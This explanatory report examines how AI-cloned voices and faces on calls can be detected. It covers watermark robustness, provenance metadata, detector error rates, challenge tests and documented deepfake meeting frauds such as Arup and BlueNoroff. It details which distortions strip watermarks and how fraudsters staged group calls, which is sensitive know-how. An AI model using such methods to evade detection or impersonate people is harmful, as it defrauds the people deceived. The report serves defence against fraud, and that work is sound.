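The detector reports a mark if the score is above a threshold, 0.5 by default. The separate numbers also show where in the clip the mark is, so a detector running during a call could in principle pick out the moment when a human hands over to a clone. San Roman and colleagues trained the two networks together and distorted the marked speech with noise, filters and echo during training, so the generator learned to make marks that survive these distortions. An optional 16-bit message identifies the version of the model that produced the speech.

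The threshold determines the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked clips that the detector flags by mistake. To set it, an engineer runs the detector on many unmarked clips and picks the score that only a tolerable share of them, such as 1%, exceed. Even a low false-positive rate can produce many errors. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that handles a billion clips a day, where a rate of 0.1% would leave staff with about a million clips to check by hand daily.

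Detectors also work poorly on watermarks they weren't trained on. In *VoxWatermark*, Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two general-purpose detectors on six kinds of watermark and tested them on three others, in new languages and accents. Given one marked and one unmarked clip, the detectors scored the marked one higher only 57% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A phone that warned its owner about AI voices would therefore need a matching detector for each provider's watermark.

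### Metadata stays with the file

Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records how the file was made. Most of it follows the C2PA standard, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The company that generates an image writes a short record, which can include its name, the model and the time, and signs it cryptographically. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether it has been altered. The record holds far more information than a watermark usually does.

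Provenance metadata is much easier to lose than a watermark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ordinary events that strip or break the metadata. OpenAI therefore puts both signals in its images, so that the watermark remains when the metadata is lost.

A phone call has no file to carry provenance metadata. The caller's phone sends a stream of compressed sound, which the listener's phone plays and discards. If the listener records the call, their phone creates a new file, and any metadata attached to it would describe that phone. A video call also has no file, because the meeting app compresses a live stream from the camera or a virtual camera program. A watermark can reach the listener because it is part of the sound.

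### What the public tools can check

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to supported audio from GPT‑Live, in ChatGPT Voice and for developers, about three weeks after the model's launch. The same day, OpenAI extended its public verification tool from images to audio.

Anyone can upload a file to the tool. It checks audio only for SynthID, since OpenAI's *Content provenance* lists C2PA checks only for images. The version for developers accepts clips of up to 60 seconds. It detects only OpenAI's own signals, so it won't recognise speech from another company's model. A positive result can include the model and the time of generation, but OpenAI warns customers not to infer who made the audio. OpenAI also says a negative result does not prove that a human was speaking. The speech may come from an older model, or something may have degraded the watermark.

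According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the SynthID Detector is now open to everyone and finds watermarks in images, video and audio from Google and partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA, with Apple to follow.

Both tools examine files, so a listener who becomes suspicious during a call has to record part of it and upload the recording while the caller waits. OpenAI recommends checking the original file where possible because compression can weaken the signal, but a listener on a call never has the original. A company could automate the recording and uploading on its own phone lines, but OpenAI strictly limits the number of requests.

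A positive watermark test shows only that software generated the voice. A hotel's booking assistant, a clone that Maria set up to take her messages and a fake finance chief would all test positive if they ran on GPT‑Live. The watermark is useful mainly against a caller who claims to be human.

Existing video marks are mostly on finished clips. Luk writes that every Google Vids clip, including those with personal avatars, carries SynthID. OpenAI put C2PA metadata in every Sora video and added a visible moving mark with the creator's name to many of them. Someone who swaps faces on their own computer during a meeting uses neither service, and open face-swapping software doesn't have to add a mark.

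### What a phone line does to a mark

A watermark must survive the processing that a call applies to sound. An ordinary phone line takes 8,000 samples a second, so it cannot carry sound above 4,000 hertz. In 2026, *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* tested a mark placed between about 2,150 and 7,300 hertz on 72 clips of telephone speech, which has only 4.5% of its energy in that band. The detector verified 94% of the clips without further processing, 86% after MP3 compression and 72% after OGG compression. Moving the mark down to between about 350 and 3,600 hertz let the detector verify all 72 clips under each of the eight distortions tested, but made the speech sound slightly worse.

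Conventional compression damages watermarks less than one might expect. *DuraMark* (2026) and *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) both present new watermarks and compare them with AudioSeal and Microsoft's WavMark. The table shows the share of marked clips that AudioSeal and WavMark still detected.

| What happened to the speech | AudioSeal | WavMark | Study |
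|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-removal software | 100% | 100% | *DuraMark* |
| Opus, at 16 kilobits a second | 98.6% | 66.5% | *DuraMark* |
| MP3, at 32 kilobits a second | 100% | 96.7% | *Latent Audio Watermarking* |
| DAC, a neural codec, at three settings | 55% to 91% | 0% | *Latent Audio Watermarking* |
| TiCodec, a neural codec that compresses harder | 0% | 0% | *Latent Audio Watermarking* |

AudioSeal's result on Opus is encouraging because Opus is a common codec for internet calls. A conventional codec keeps an approximation of the waveform, but the neural codecs in the last two rows reduce speech to a short series of codes and generate new sound from them. Anything the codes don't describe is lost, and they tend to leave out faint additions to the waveform, such as a watermark. *NeuMark* (2026) also found that AudioSeal and WavMark were highly competitive under ordinary signal processing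 but much weaker after neural codecs. This weakness will matter more for calls as phone and meeting apps adopt neural codecs to save bandwidth.

Newer watermarks address this by putting the mark into the codes themselves. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* introduces DeltaMark, which kept between 96.5% and 99.5% of its marks after DAC, but only 7% after TiCodec. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) describes a mark of this kind for speech from Moshi, a full-duplex model. The mark survives neural codecs, but not a recording that begins partway through one of the codec's short frames, and a listener who starts recording in the middle of a call has no way to align the recording with the frames. According to the paper, added marks such as AudioSeal's are the better choice where the codec keeps the waveform nearly intact, so a provider has to guess which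 kind of line its customers will use.

Distortion can also make unmarked speech look marked. *KeyBound* (2026), which introduces another watermark, set its detection threshold so that 1% of clean unmarked clips exceeded it, then applied 14 distortions to unmarked speech and remeasured the rate. Seven left it at about 1%, but noise-removal software raised it to 12.7% and loud background noise to 80%. After audio passed through the neural codec EnCodec, AudioSeal's detector flagged 85% of marked clips, but also 58% of unmarked ones. When the threshold was raised to restore the intended false-positive rate, it detected only 9% of marked clips. A badly calibrated detector could therefore misidentify a real person calling from a noisy street as software.

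Many listeners would check a call by re-recording it with a second phone held to the loudspeaker. In the survey *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine watermarks and found that none withstood every distortion, and that no designer had claimed their watermark would survive re-recording. The documentation for OpenAI's and Google's checking tools gives no comparable figures for SynthID, so nobody outside the companies can say how often it survives a phone call.

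### What a missing mark is worth

Suppose that 10% of calls use a fake voice and that the listener's detector finds a mark on 30% of those. Both figures are invented for illustration. Suppose also that the detector never flags a genuine caller. Out of 1,000 calls, 100 are fake, and the detector finds a mark on 30 of them. The other 70 fakes have no detectable mark, and neither do the 900 genuine calls. So 70 of the 970 unmarked calls are fake, or about 7%. In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are fake and *d* is the share of fakes on which the detector finds a mark,

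P(fake, given no mark) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

The listener began with a 10% chance that the call was fake and still has a 7% chance after the check. The result depends heavily on *d*:

| Fakes with a detectable mark | Unmarked calls per 1,000 | Fakes among them | Chance that an unmarked call is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 995 | 95 | 9.5% |
| 30% | 970 | 70 | 7.2% |
| 60% | 940 | 40 | 4.3% |
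| 90% | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |

The lower rows of this table would apply if nearly all generated speech carried a mark that survived the phone line. For fraud, the top row is probably closer to the truth, because an honest company's assistant will carry a mark, but a scammer posing as someone's grandson can choose software that doesn't add one.

Finding a mark is much stronger evidence if the false-positive rate stays low. With *d* at 30% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 30 fakes and 9 genuine callers, so 77% of flagged calls are fake. If noise-removal software on the line raised the false-positive rate to 12.7%, as it did in *KeyBound*, the detector would flag 114 genuine callers along with the 30 fakes, and only 21% of flagged calls would be fake.

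### Marking the genuine caller instead

Some researchers watermark real people's speech instead of AI-generated speech. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents an iPhone and Android app that does this during a call. The caller's phone plays six tones too high for people to hear and records how they bounce off the moving mouth, jaw and cheeks. The app encodes this movement as a watermark in the outgoing speech, and the listener's app checks that the watermark is present and that the movement matches the words. The process adds less than a fifth of a second of delay.

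The team tested the detector on 22 speakers and eight phones. By the end of training it recognised about 93% of genuine speech and accepted 1% of clips in which an attacker only played a recording or a synthetic voice. When the fake voice was paired with the mouth movements of someone else saying the same sentence at the same time, the detector accepted 37% of replayed recordings and 30% of synthetic ones. A fraudster using a voice converter produces something like this automatically, because their own mouth forms the words. The app then relies on the converter's delay to put the voice out of step with the mouth, but converters are getting faster, and the fastest one the team measured had a delay of 36 milliseconds.

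*CallShield* (2026) authenticates callers with a secret key that the two phones share in advance. The listener's phone sends a challenge, hidden in the speech as a watermark, that only a phone with the key can answer. Even on clean speech, the watermark alone delivered messages without bit errors only 67% of the time, so the system adds error correction and repeats failed messages. With these, it authenticated callers 99.2% of the time on clean speech and over 95% under common distortions, and it never accepted an unauthorised caller. However, it identifies the phone rather than the person holding it.

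When genuine callers carry the mark, a missing mark is evidence that a call is fake. Suppose, unrealistically, that everyone in the same 1,000 calls used an app that recognised 93% of genuine callers and accepted 1% of fakes. Of the 162 unmarked calls, 99 would be fake, or about 61% instead of 7%. But both people need the same app, which is feasible for a company's finance staff and much less so for a family whose grandparents have a landline.

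Watermarking real speech can also mislead detection software. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) added the PerTh watermark to 100 genuine English recordings, and a commercial deepfake detector's false alarm rate on them rose from 4% to 13%. The vendor confirmed that it had trained the detector on a lot of synthetic speech carrying PerTh, so the detector had learned to treat the mark as a sign of a fake. Training on real and fake speech with the same marks fixed the problem in the researchers' own detector.

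### What listeners can hear

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether people can recognize cloned voices without watermarks, provenance metadata or detection tools. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' instant tool and played clips to 604 listeners, who each did one of two tasks.

In one task, Barrington and colleagues played listeners two clips and asked whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that person, listeners said yes about 80% of the time, but the typical listener said yes only 11% of the time for two different people with similar voices. In the other task, listeners heard one clip and decided whether it was real or AI. They correctly identified 61% of clones and 67% of real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Longer clips made this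 easier. The clips averaged about five seconds, so a listener on a real call would hear more speech.

Listeners have become more suspicious since 2021 but no better at spotting fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 listening game on a larger scale, with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that players recognised | 72.9% | 71.2% |
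| Real recordings that players recognised | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Accuracy of the researchers' detection software | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Players now took more than a third of real recordings for fakes. The share of fakes they recognised was stable overall but differed between systems. They recognised about 75% of fakes from one older family of models but only 61% from commercial services, which are the easiest for a fraudster to use. Practice raised accuracy from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after 15, but it stopped helping after about 20. Players were told the answer after each round, which doesn't happen on a phone call. They were also listening for fakes, which must have made them warier than someone picking up a call from a colleague.

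A small study suggests that a scam script makes it harder to tell AI voices from human ones. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short openings of scam calls to 22 people, who were right only 37.5% of the time. Many listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both kinds of voice. The exact figure is unreliable with so few people and clips. The more useful finding is that people were often confident when they were wrong. The AI voices were generic, so nobody had to judge whether a voice matched a real person.

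All of these listeners heard strangers' voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that people have a detailed and robust memory of the voices of partners and close friends, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool them. This is consistent with the Ferrari case, in which an executive noticed something wrong with a voice he knew. Familiarity offers less protection to a clerk who has heard the finance chief speak twice at company meetings.

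People do no better with faces. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies in which 86,155 participants judged fakes of all kinds correctly 55.5% of the time. They did best on audio, at 62%.

### Detection software on a real call

Software outperforms people in these studies by more than 20 percentage points, and the best laboratory results are better still. In *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), the company Neural Defend reports an equal error rate of 0.56% on a public collection of English and Chinese recordings, meaning that the software missed 0.56% of fakes when set to wrongly flag the same share of real speech.

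Synthetic speech is harder to detect on calls. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) played real and synthetic speech through Zoom, WeChat, Telegram and four other apps and recorded the output, producing about 600 hours of material. They then trained the same kind of detector on different data and compared the error rates.

| What the detector trained on | Error on the original audio | Error after the call |
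|---|---|---|
| One of eight existing public collections | 30% to 51% | 34% to 49% |
| The team's own speech, before the call | 5.4% | 13.8% |
| The team's own speech, after the call | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Both versions, matched sound by sound | 4.8% | 6.8% |

The apps suppress noise, cancel echo and compress the speech. They preserve the words but alter the fine acoustic detail that detectors check for traces of synthesis. The method in the last row trains the detector to produce similar results for the same speech sound before and after the call, which steers it towards traces that survive the call. Accuracy also varies by app. The detector trained on audio from before the call had an error rate of 6.8% on Zoom and 20.4% on QQ, a Chinese messaging service.

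At an error rate of 13.8%, the software would flag 86 of the 100 fakes and 124 of the 900 genuine callers in the 1,000 illustrative calls above, so most of the callers it flagged would be genuine.

Equal error rates also overstate how well detectors work in use, because the researcher finds the best threshold after seeing the answers, while someone who installs a detector has to choose it beforehand. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) took a detector with an equal error rate of 0.21% on its home dataset and ran it at the same threshold on recordings from elsewhere. It rejected 78.7% of the real speech. The equal error rate on the new recordings was 11.2%, which doesn't show that the detector was unusable at its original threshold.

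Two further gaps make it hard to say how well commercial detectors would do on a phone line. Most of them expect a complete recording, and *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes live streams as an understudied problem. Shared tests are also lacking. Podonos, which runs a public ranking of detectors, has released two telephone-quality versions of its 4,524 test clips, but nobody had published results on them as of November 2026, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026).

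### Asking the caller to do something

A listener on a live call can test the caller, which someone examining a recording can't do. In a challenge-response test, the caller has to do something unpredictable that a generator handles badly, such as turning their head sharply or passing a hand across their face. A prerecorded video can't comply, but a live face swap copies the movements of the person behind it, so checking that the head turned isn't enough. Software or an attentive listener has to look for the visible errors the movement provokes, such as a flickering edge or a face that stops resembling the target in profile.

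Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, measured how much this helps. Six volunteers took part in 108 video sessions. They appeared as themselves in 36, and in the rest one of two free programs, DeepFaceLive or FaceFusion, replaced their face with one of 24 other people's. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then performed five to nine random actions. The researchers scored the video with an existing deepfake detector that had not been trained on output from either program.

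When the volunteers sat still, the detector gave a swapped session a more suspicious score than a genuine one in 87.8% of possible pairs. When they performed the actions, the average rose to 98.8%. The complete system, which also required people to finish each action in time, missed 2 of the 72 swaps and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. Rejecting one in nine genuine sessions is a serious drawback for a bank that checks customers by video, and would be awkward in a meeting with a manager.

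Some actions had stopped working. Covering part of the face is a popular challenge because older programs painted the false face over the hand. FaceFusion has an optional feature that recognises objects in front of the face and leaves them visible. With it switched on, the detector did worse when volunteers covered their faces (84.0%) than when they sat still (91.0%). The researchers didn't run the same test with the feature off, so they can't be sure the feature was the cause, and with six volunteers the comparison is tentative. But the result shows how such tests can become outdated. GOTCHA, an earlier study of the same approach, used face-swapping programs from around 2022, so security checks based on its results could now ask callers for the wrong gesture.

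Delay was a further clue. A typical genuine volunteer took 3.1 seconds to satisfy the system, compared with 3.6 seconds with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. This clue will become less useful as computers get faster, and a slow connection also delays honest callers. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, propose a check that needs no cooperation. It estimates from the video where on the screen the caller is looking, taking into account what the screen is showing at that moment.

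A challenge also has to suit the kind of fake. AVTR-1, the system that animates a portrait from sound, controls only the head, brow, eyes and mouth. Such an avatar has no hands, so asking it to touch its nose should expose it, though the same request no longer exposes a real person using face-swapping software. Listeners rarely know which kind of fake they are facing, which is a reason to make more than one request.

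Voice challenges have become less reliable in the same way. Talking over a caller could expose a system that waited for the other person to finish speaking. Full-duplex models such as GPT‑Live don't have that weakness, so handling interruptions well is now only weak evidence that a caller is human.

The Ferrari executive's question about the book tested what the caller knew, so better voice models don't make it easier to answer. Shared keys have the same advantage, as does hanging up and calling back on a known number. But a private question works only while the answer stays private. An executive whose email a fraudster has read may have no safe questions left, and one who asks the same question on every call reveals the answer to anyone listening in.

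## Calls in which several people are impersonated at once

The Ferrari executive heard only one impersonated voice and exposed it with a question about a book. Other fraudsters have filled a video meeting with impersonations of people the victim knows. If the victim doubts one of them, the others' calm seems like a reason to stop doubting, but their apparent agreement isn't evidence because one party controls them all.

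### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The South China Morning Post's *‘Everyone looked real’* reports that the sender wanted him to carry out a secret transaction. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to legislators in June 2024, describes a phishing email that invited him to a group video conference.

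The employee was suspicious at first, but several people in the meeting "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized", according to CNN's account of what police said, quoted in Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the invitation was for a meeting with four to six staff, and that the supposed finance chief spent most of it giving instructions and then left in a hurry. Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), to five local bank accounts.

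He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain. Police received the report on 29 January and announced the case in February without naming the company. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. A spokesperson said that "fake voices and images were used" and that nobody had compromised the company's internal systems (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*).

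Hong Kong police had seen scammers use one-to-one video calls before, but not a fake meeting with several participants. Baron Chan, the officer who briefed reporters, said everyone on the call except the victim was fake. The fraudsters also contacted Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, and told other employees to attend the meeting. Each message seemed to confirm the others, though the same people sent them all.

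### Why recorded faces were enough

According to Hong Kong Free Press, Chan said in February that the fakes had no dialogue with the victim and that the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance, using YouTube footage of the executives. News reports often differ from this police account and describe the false finance chief asking the employee for money. China Daily (2024) reported in March that investigators thought the fraudsters had matched video of the executives to recorded voices. In its June reply, the government repeated that there was "actually no interaction" and added that the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message.

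The official accounts of the most famous deepfake meeting are consistent, so the group call was almost certainly a recording. None of the false colleagues could reply, so it was probably not a live simulation. The one-to-one video calls are less clear, because The Standard does not report whether anybody answered live on them.

A recording can't answer questions, so the fraudsters needed the employee to stay quiet. Tyler Chan, another police officer, explained that subordinates rarely interrupt their supervisors, and that scammers claim to be busy and leave immediately after giving instructions. The size of the meeting probably helped too, because most people in a meeting of six are usually silent, while a colleague's silence on a one-to-one call is alarming.

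In May 2024, an employee of a Hong Kong trading company spent nearly 30 minutes on a video conference with someone posing as its finance chief, who told the employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million. Police believe the fraudster played altered public videos during the call.

### Singapore and BlueNoroff

*Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (Singapore Police Force, 2025) describes a fraud against a finance director at a multinational company in Singapore. On 24 March 2025, someone posing as the company's chief financial officer invited him over WhatsApp to a video conference about restructuring the regional business. A supposed lawyer then phoned to stress confidentiality, and the fraudsters had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day they brought the conference forward, and he joined a Zoom call with a fake chief executive and others. On 26 March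 he transferred more than US$499,000.

He realised what had happened when the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million on 27 March. He alerted his bank, and by the next day police in Hong Kong had frozen over US$494,000 of the money. Singapore police seized the rest from a local account. In their statement, they attributed the false executives to deepfake technology but did not say whether anyone on the call could answer questions.

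Other groups have used false meetings to break into computers. In June 2025 the security company Huntress investigated an attack on an employee of a cryptocurrency foundation. It attributed the attack with high confidence to BlueNoroff, a North Korean state-sponsored group that steals cryptocurrency. The employee accepted a meeting request from an outside contact on Telegram, a messaging app, and several weeks later joined what looked like a group Zoom call with some external contacts and several of the foundation's senior leaders, who were deepfakes. The employee's microphone did not work, which prevented any questions, and the false leaders recommended a Zoom extension to fix it. The extension was malware.

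Huntress does not explain how the attackers faked the leaders, but later investigations of the same group found that it used recordings. Kaspersky's *BlueNoroff targets executives on Windows and macOS using AI-driven tools* (2025) describes staged meetings that replayed videos of earlier victims. Arctic Wolf's *BlueNoroff Uses ClickFix, Fileless PowerShell, and AI-Generated Fake Zoom Meetings* draws on more than 950 files that investigators recovered from the attackers' server after an attack in January 2026. The "meeting" was a web page made to look like Zoom, with no live participants. Clips played in a loop, and the marker that shows who is speaking jumped to a random person every three to five seconds.

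The attackers appear to have used the faces of people the target was likely to know. Some were AI-generated portraits or composites, and others were real webcam footage of earlier victims that the page had secretly recorded. Arctic Wolf identified 100 further targets, nearly half of them chief executives or founders.

A victim's description of such a call is therefore weak evidence of how the attackers faked it. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes a similar attack by a group that overlaps with BlueNoroff. The victim reported seeing what appeared to be a deepfake of another company's chief executive, but the investigators could not verify that the attackers had used AI, and a stolen recording would have looked at least as convincing.

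### A false meeting with a prime minister

The most elaborate case so far came to light in Singapore in May 2026. Someone posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet invited a businessman by WhatsApp to a meeting with the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists the apparent participants, who included Wong, Singapore's president, another minister, central bank staff, Canada's foreign minister and an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates. The fake officials gave a briefing on the Strait of Hormuz, and the fake Wong closed the meeting by acknowledging the victim's attendance.

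A supposed lawyer contacted the victim afterwards and asked for money. The victim believed he was lending the government urgent funding, and the lawyer promised repayment within 15 days, according to Mothership's *Fake Zoom call with PM Wong* (2026). He lost at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million) and discovered the fraud when he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet.

Police concluded from the footage that the fraudsters had laid false speech over recorded video. The lips did not match the words, and parts of the background were distorted. All the speech came through one Zoom account instead of each speaker's own. Anyone who knew to look for this could have seen it as direct evidence of a single controller, and a more natural face or voice would not have hidden it.

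None of these accounts describes a fake colleague answering a victim's question during a group call. Speech models that listen while they talk could make such answers possible, and a fraudster could then let the victim speak freely. Victims in the known cases have already sent large sums after meetings in which they had no real chance to speak.

Impersonating one person can be enough, however. In April 2026 the chief executive of a company in Singapore took a WhatsApp call from a fraudster impersonating the chairman, and the company transferred US$36.3 million over the following days, according to Mothership (2026). The deceived chief executive told the finance chief to arrange the money, so the finance chief's instructions came from a real and familiar superior.

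### Why agreement persuades people

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated each volunteer in a group of people who were secretly working for him. He asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but in some rounds everyone else gave the same wrong one. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports that volunteers went along with the group in 37% of those rounds on average.

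Psychologists distinguish between conforming because others seem to know something (informational influence) and conforming to avoid standing out (normative influence). An employee in a fake meeting feels both pressures. The colleagues' calm suggests that somebody has already checked the request, and challenging the finance chief in front of them would be embarrassing. The employee also has a harder task than Asch's volunteers, who could see the lines for themselves.

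Recent experiments have tested whether groups of AI agents have similar effects. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. Everyone read the same arguments, so only the number of apparent speakers differed. When the chatbots disagreed with the participant, three of them moved the participant's opinion an average of 0.51 points towards their own on a six-point scale, while a single chatbot moved it 0.16 points away from its own. Five chatbots were no more persuasive than three, and some participants' opinions moved further from theirs. The number of chatbots made no significant difference to opinions on self-driving cars.

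Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment shows how unanimous advice affects people whose first answer was right. Each of the 348 participants made 50 predictions on one of three subjects: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Participants answered alone, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. The table covers the 89 participants who had three advisers.

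| Prediction | Switched to the advisers' majority answer: all three agreed | Two of three agreed | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice: all three agreed | Two of three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

When one adviser dissented, people changed their answers about half as often. Unanimous advice was more often correct, so following it was often sensible. But when a unanimous panel was wrong, most people who had started with the right answer gave it up. Agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number, since people did not consistently rely more on larger panels.

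Disagreement among the agents also slowed changes of opinion in an experiment by Lee and Lee (2026), *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, which put 127 people in group chats with three AI agents. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant from the start, and least when only one did. In a third version, one agent opposed the participant at first and the other two later adopted its view. Participants' confidence then rose late but stayed high, as if each agent's change of view were new evidence. Some participants thought the agents sounded scripted, suspected that they were coordinated, and held to their original view more firmly.

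A persuader can also use someone who seems to be in the listener's own position. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people talked to a chatbot that promoted healthy eating. In some conversations a second chatbot, called Yuu, listened alongside the participant, raised doubts and then agreed in the third of five turns. Participants changed their attitudes more when Yuu agreed, and most of all when they had chatted with Yuu beforehand. They changed their attitudes less when Yuu stayed unconvinced. In the false meeting with Wong, supposed representatives of the investment company BlackRock filled the same role. The fraudsters introduced the victim alongside them as one of several private-sector participants.

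These experiments are an imperfect guide to fraud. The participants knew they were dealing with AI, wrote or read text, and risked no money. Someone who believes the speakers are human colleagues probably has more reason to defer to them, so the experiments may understate the effect. None of them measured whether familiar faces make people more likely to approve a payment.

Letting a model decide would not necessarily help. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that language models also conform to a majority. They conformed in 13.3% of cases when they had no information about the others' identity, and in 17.4% when the majority were other AIs in a test that contrasted AIs with humans.

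### What four colleagues are worth as evidence

Counting heads is reasonable when each person has judged the matter separately. Suppose that, before a meeting, an employee thinks a payment request is as likely to be genuine as fraudulent, so the odds are 1 to 1. Four familiar colleagues then appear and support it. Suppose also that each colleague would support a genuine request five times as often as a fraudulent one. If their judgements are independent, the employee multiplies the odds by five for each colleague:

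1 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625

The odds are now 625 to 1 that the request is genuine, which leaves a 0.16% chance of fraud. Almost anyone would pay.

If a single fraudster would control all four colleagues, the first still multiplies the odds that the call is genuine by five, because staging even one convincing colleague takes some effort. But if the first is fake, the other three are too, and they will agree whatever the truth is. Their agreement therefore leaves the odds near 5 to 1, and the chance of fraud is about 17%.

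An employee rarely knows which situation applies. Let *q* be the chance that, if the request is fraudulent, one party controls everyone on the call. For simplicity, assume that all four colleagues always support a genuine request. Assume also that a real colleague mistakenly supports a fraudulent one a fifth of the time, and that a single controller manages to stage all four a fifth of the time. The odds that the request is genuine are then

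1 / [*q*/5 + (1 − *q*)/625] = 625 / (1 + 124*q*)

| Chance that one party controls a fraudulent call | Odds that the request is genuine | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 625 to 1 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 279 to 1 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 47 to 1 | 2.1% |
| 50% | 10 to 1 | 9.2% |
| 100% | 5 to 1 | 16.7% |

A small chance that one person controls all the other participants removes most of the value of the group, and adding people barely restores it. With *q* at 10%, even a hundred colleagues could not raise the odds above 50 to 1, because a controller who can fake four can fake a hundred. The factor of five is also generous. As convincing fakes get cheaper, familiar faces become nearly as common in frauds as in real meetings, and the factor falls towards one, where seeing them gives the employee no evidence that the meeting is real.

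People do not seem to make this correction on their own. *The Illusion of Consensus* reports four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion based on a false consensus as in one supported by several independent primary sources. Yousif, Aboody and Keil had already described the same failure in *Any consensus will do*. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found it in AI advice. Participants treated agreement between two outputs as evidence, although both came from the same model. Agreement made them more likely to follow the advice and less likely to catch its errors.

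### Rules that examine one person at a time

Most of the safeguards described so far protect one person at a time. A consent check tests whether a person agreed to a particular clone, and a voice filter tests whether the output matches that person's approved voice. Suppose a company's five directors each consent to a clone that answers routine questions. Someone in the company then puts all five clones on a call, where they urge a clerk to approve a payment. Every voice matches its consent recording, and each clone may be saying something its owner would plausibly say. But the clerk is misled into thinking that five directors have considered the payment separately, and no check on a single voice can detect this.

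Disclosure would not correct that impression, just as labels would not correct the one left by the five simulated economists who praise a tax plan. Anthropic's rule on how widely a view is held comes closest to describing this wrong, but it applies to customers and doesn't specify how anyone would notice a breach.

The documented frauds would have been even harder for a provider to notice. The BlueNoroff attackers assembled their meetings in ordinary video-editing software. The only AI image generator Arctic Wolf's investigators found behind the recovered files was ChatGPT, which had made seven of the portraits. Provenance metadata still attached to these images helped the investigators identify their source, but it was no use to the victims, who saw only a web page imitating Zoom. Each portrait probably looked to the provider like a request for one face, and the genuine webcam footage involved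 no AI provider.

### Limits on simulating groups

A ban on simulating more than one real person in a session would be easy for a provider to enforce but too broad. It would prevent a student from listening to John Stuart Mill argue with Immanuel Kant, and an employee from rehearsing a presentation by text in front of four simulated directors. Neither simulation misleads anyone about what the real people think of a current decision.

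A narrower limit would apply only when voice or video of several living people reaches someone other than the requester. The provider could require each person to consent to the stated purpose and to appearing with the others, since a director who approved a clone to answer routine questions has not agreed to have it endorse a payment alongside four colleagues. The provider would also have to track clones across sessions. An account that clones a firm's chief executive, finance chief and lawyer in one week deserves a review, even if it never runs two of the clones together.

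The limit would not have stopped any of the group frauds described above, and fraudsters could avoid it by spreading the clones over several providers, running open models or editing recorded clips. It is useful because it makes live versions of these frauds harder to produce with commercial tools and prevents companies from presenting simulated panels as independent opinions.

When one model plays everyone on a call, it has information the listener lacks, namely that it generates all the speakers and their agreement cannot be independent. A useful rule would forbid the model from letting one simulated real person vouch for another, or for a request, to a listener who may act on it. The model could follow this rule without judging whether the requester is honest. The rule would allow a simulated debate between economists but stop a simulated finance chief from telling a clerk that the chief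 executive has approved a transfer.

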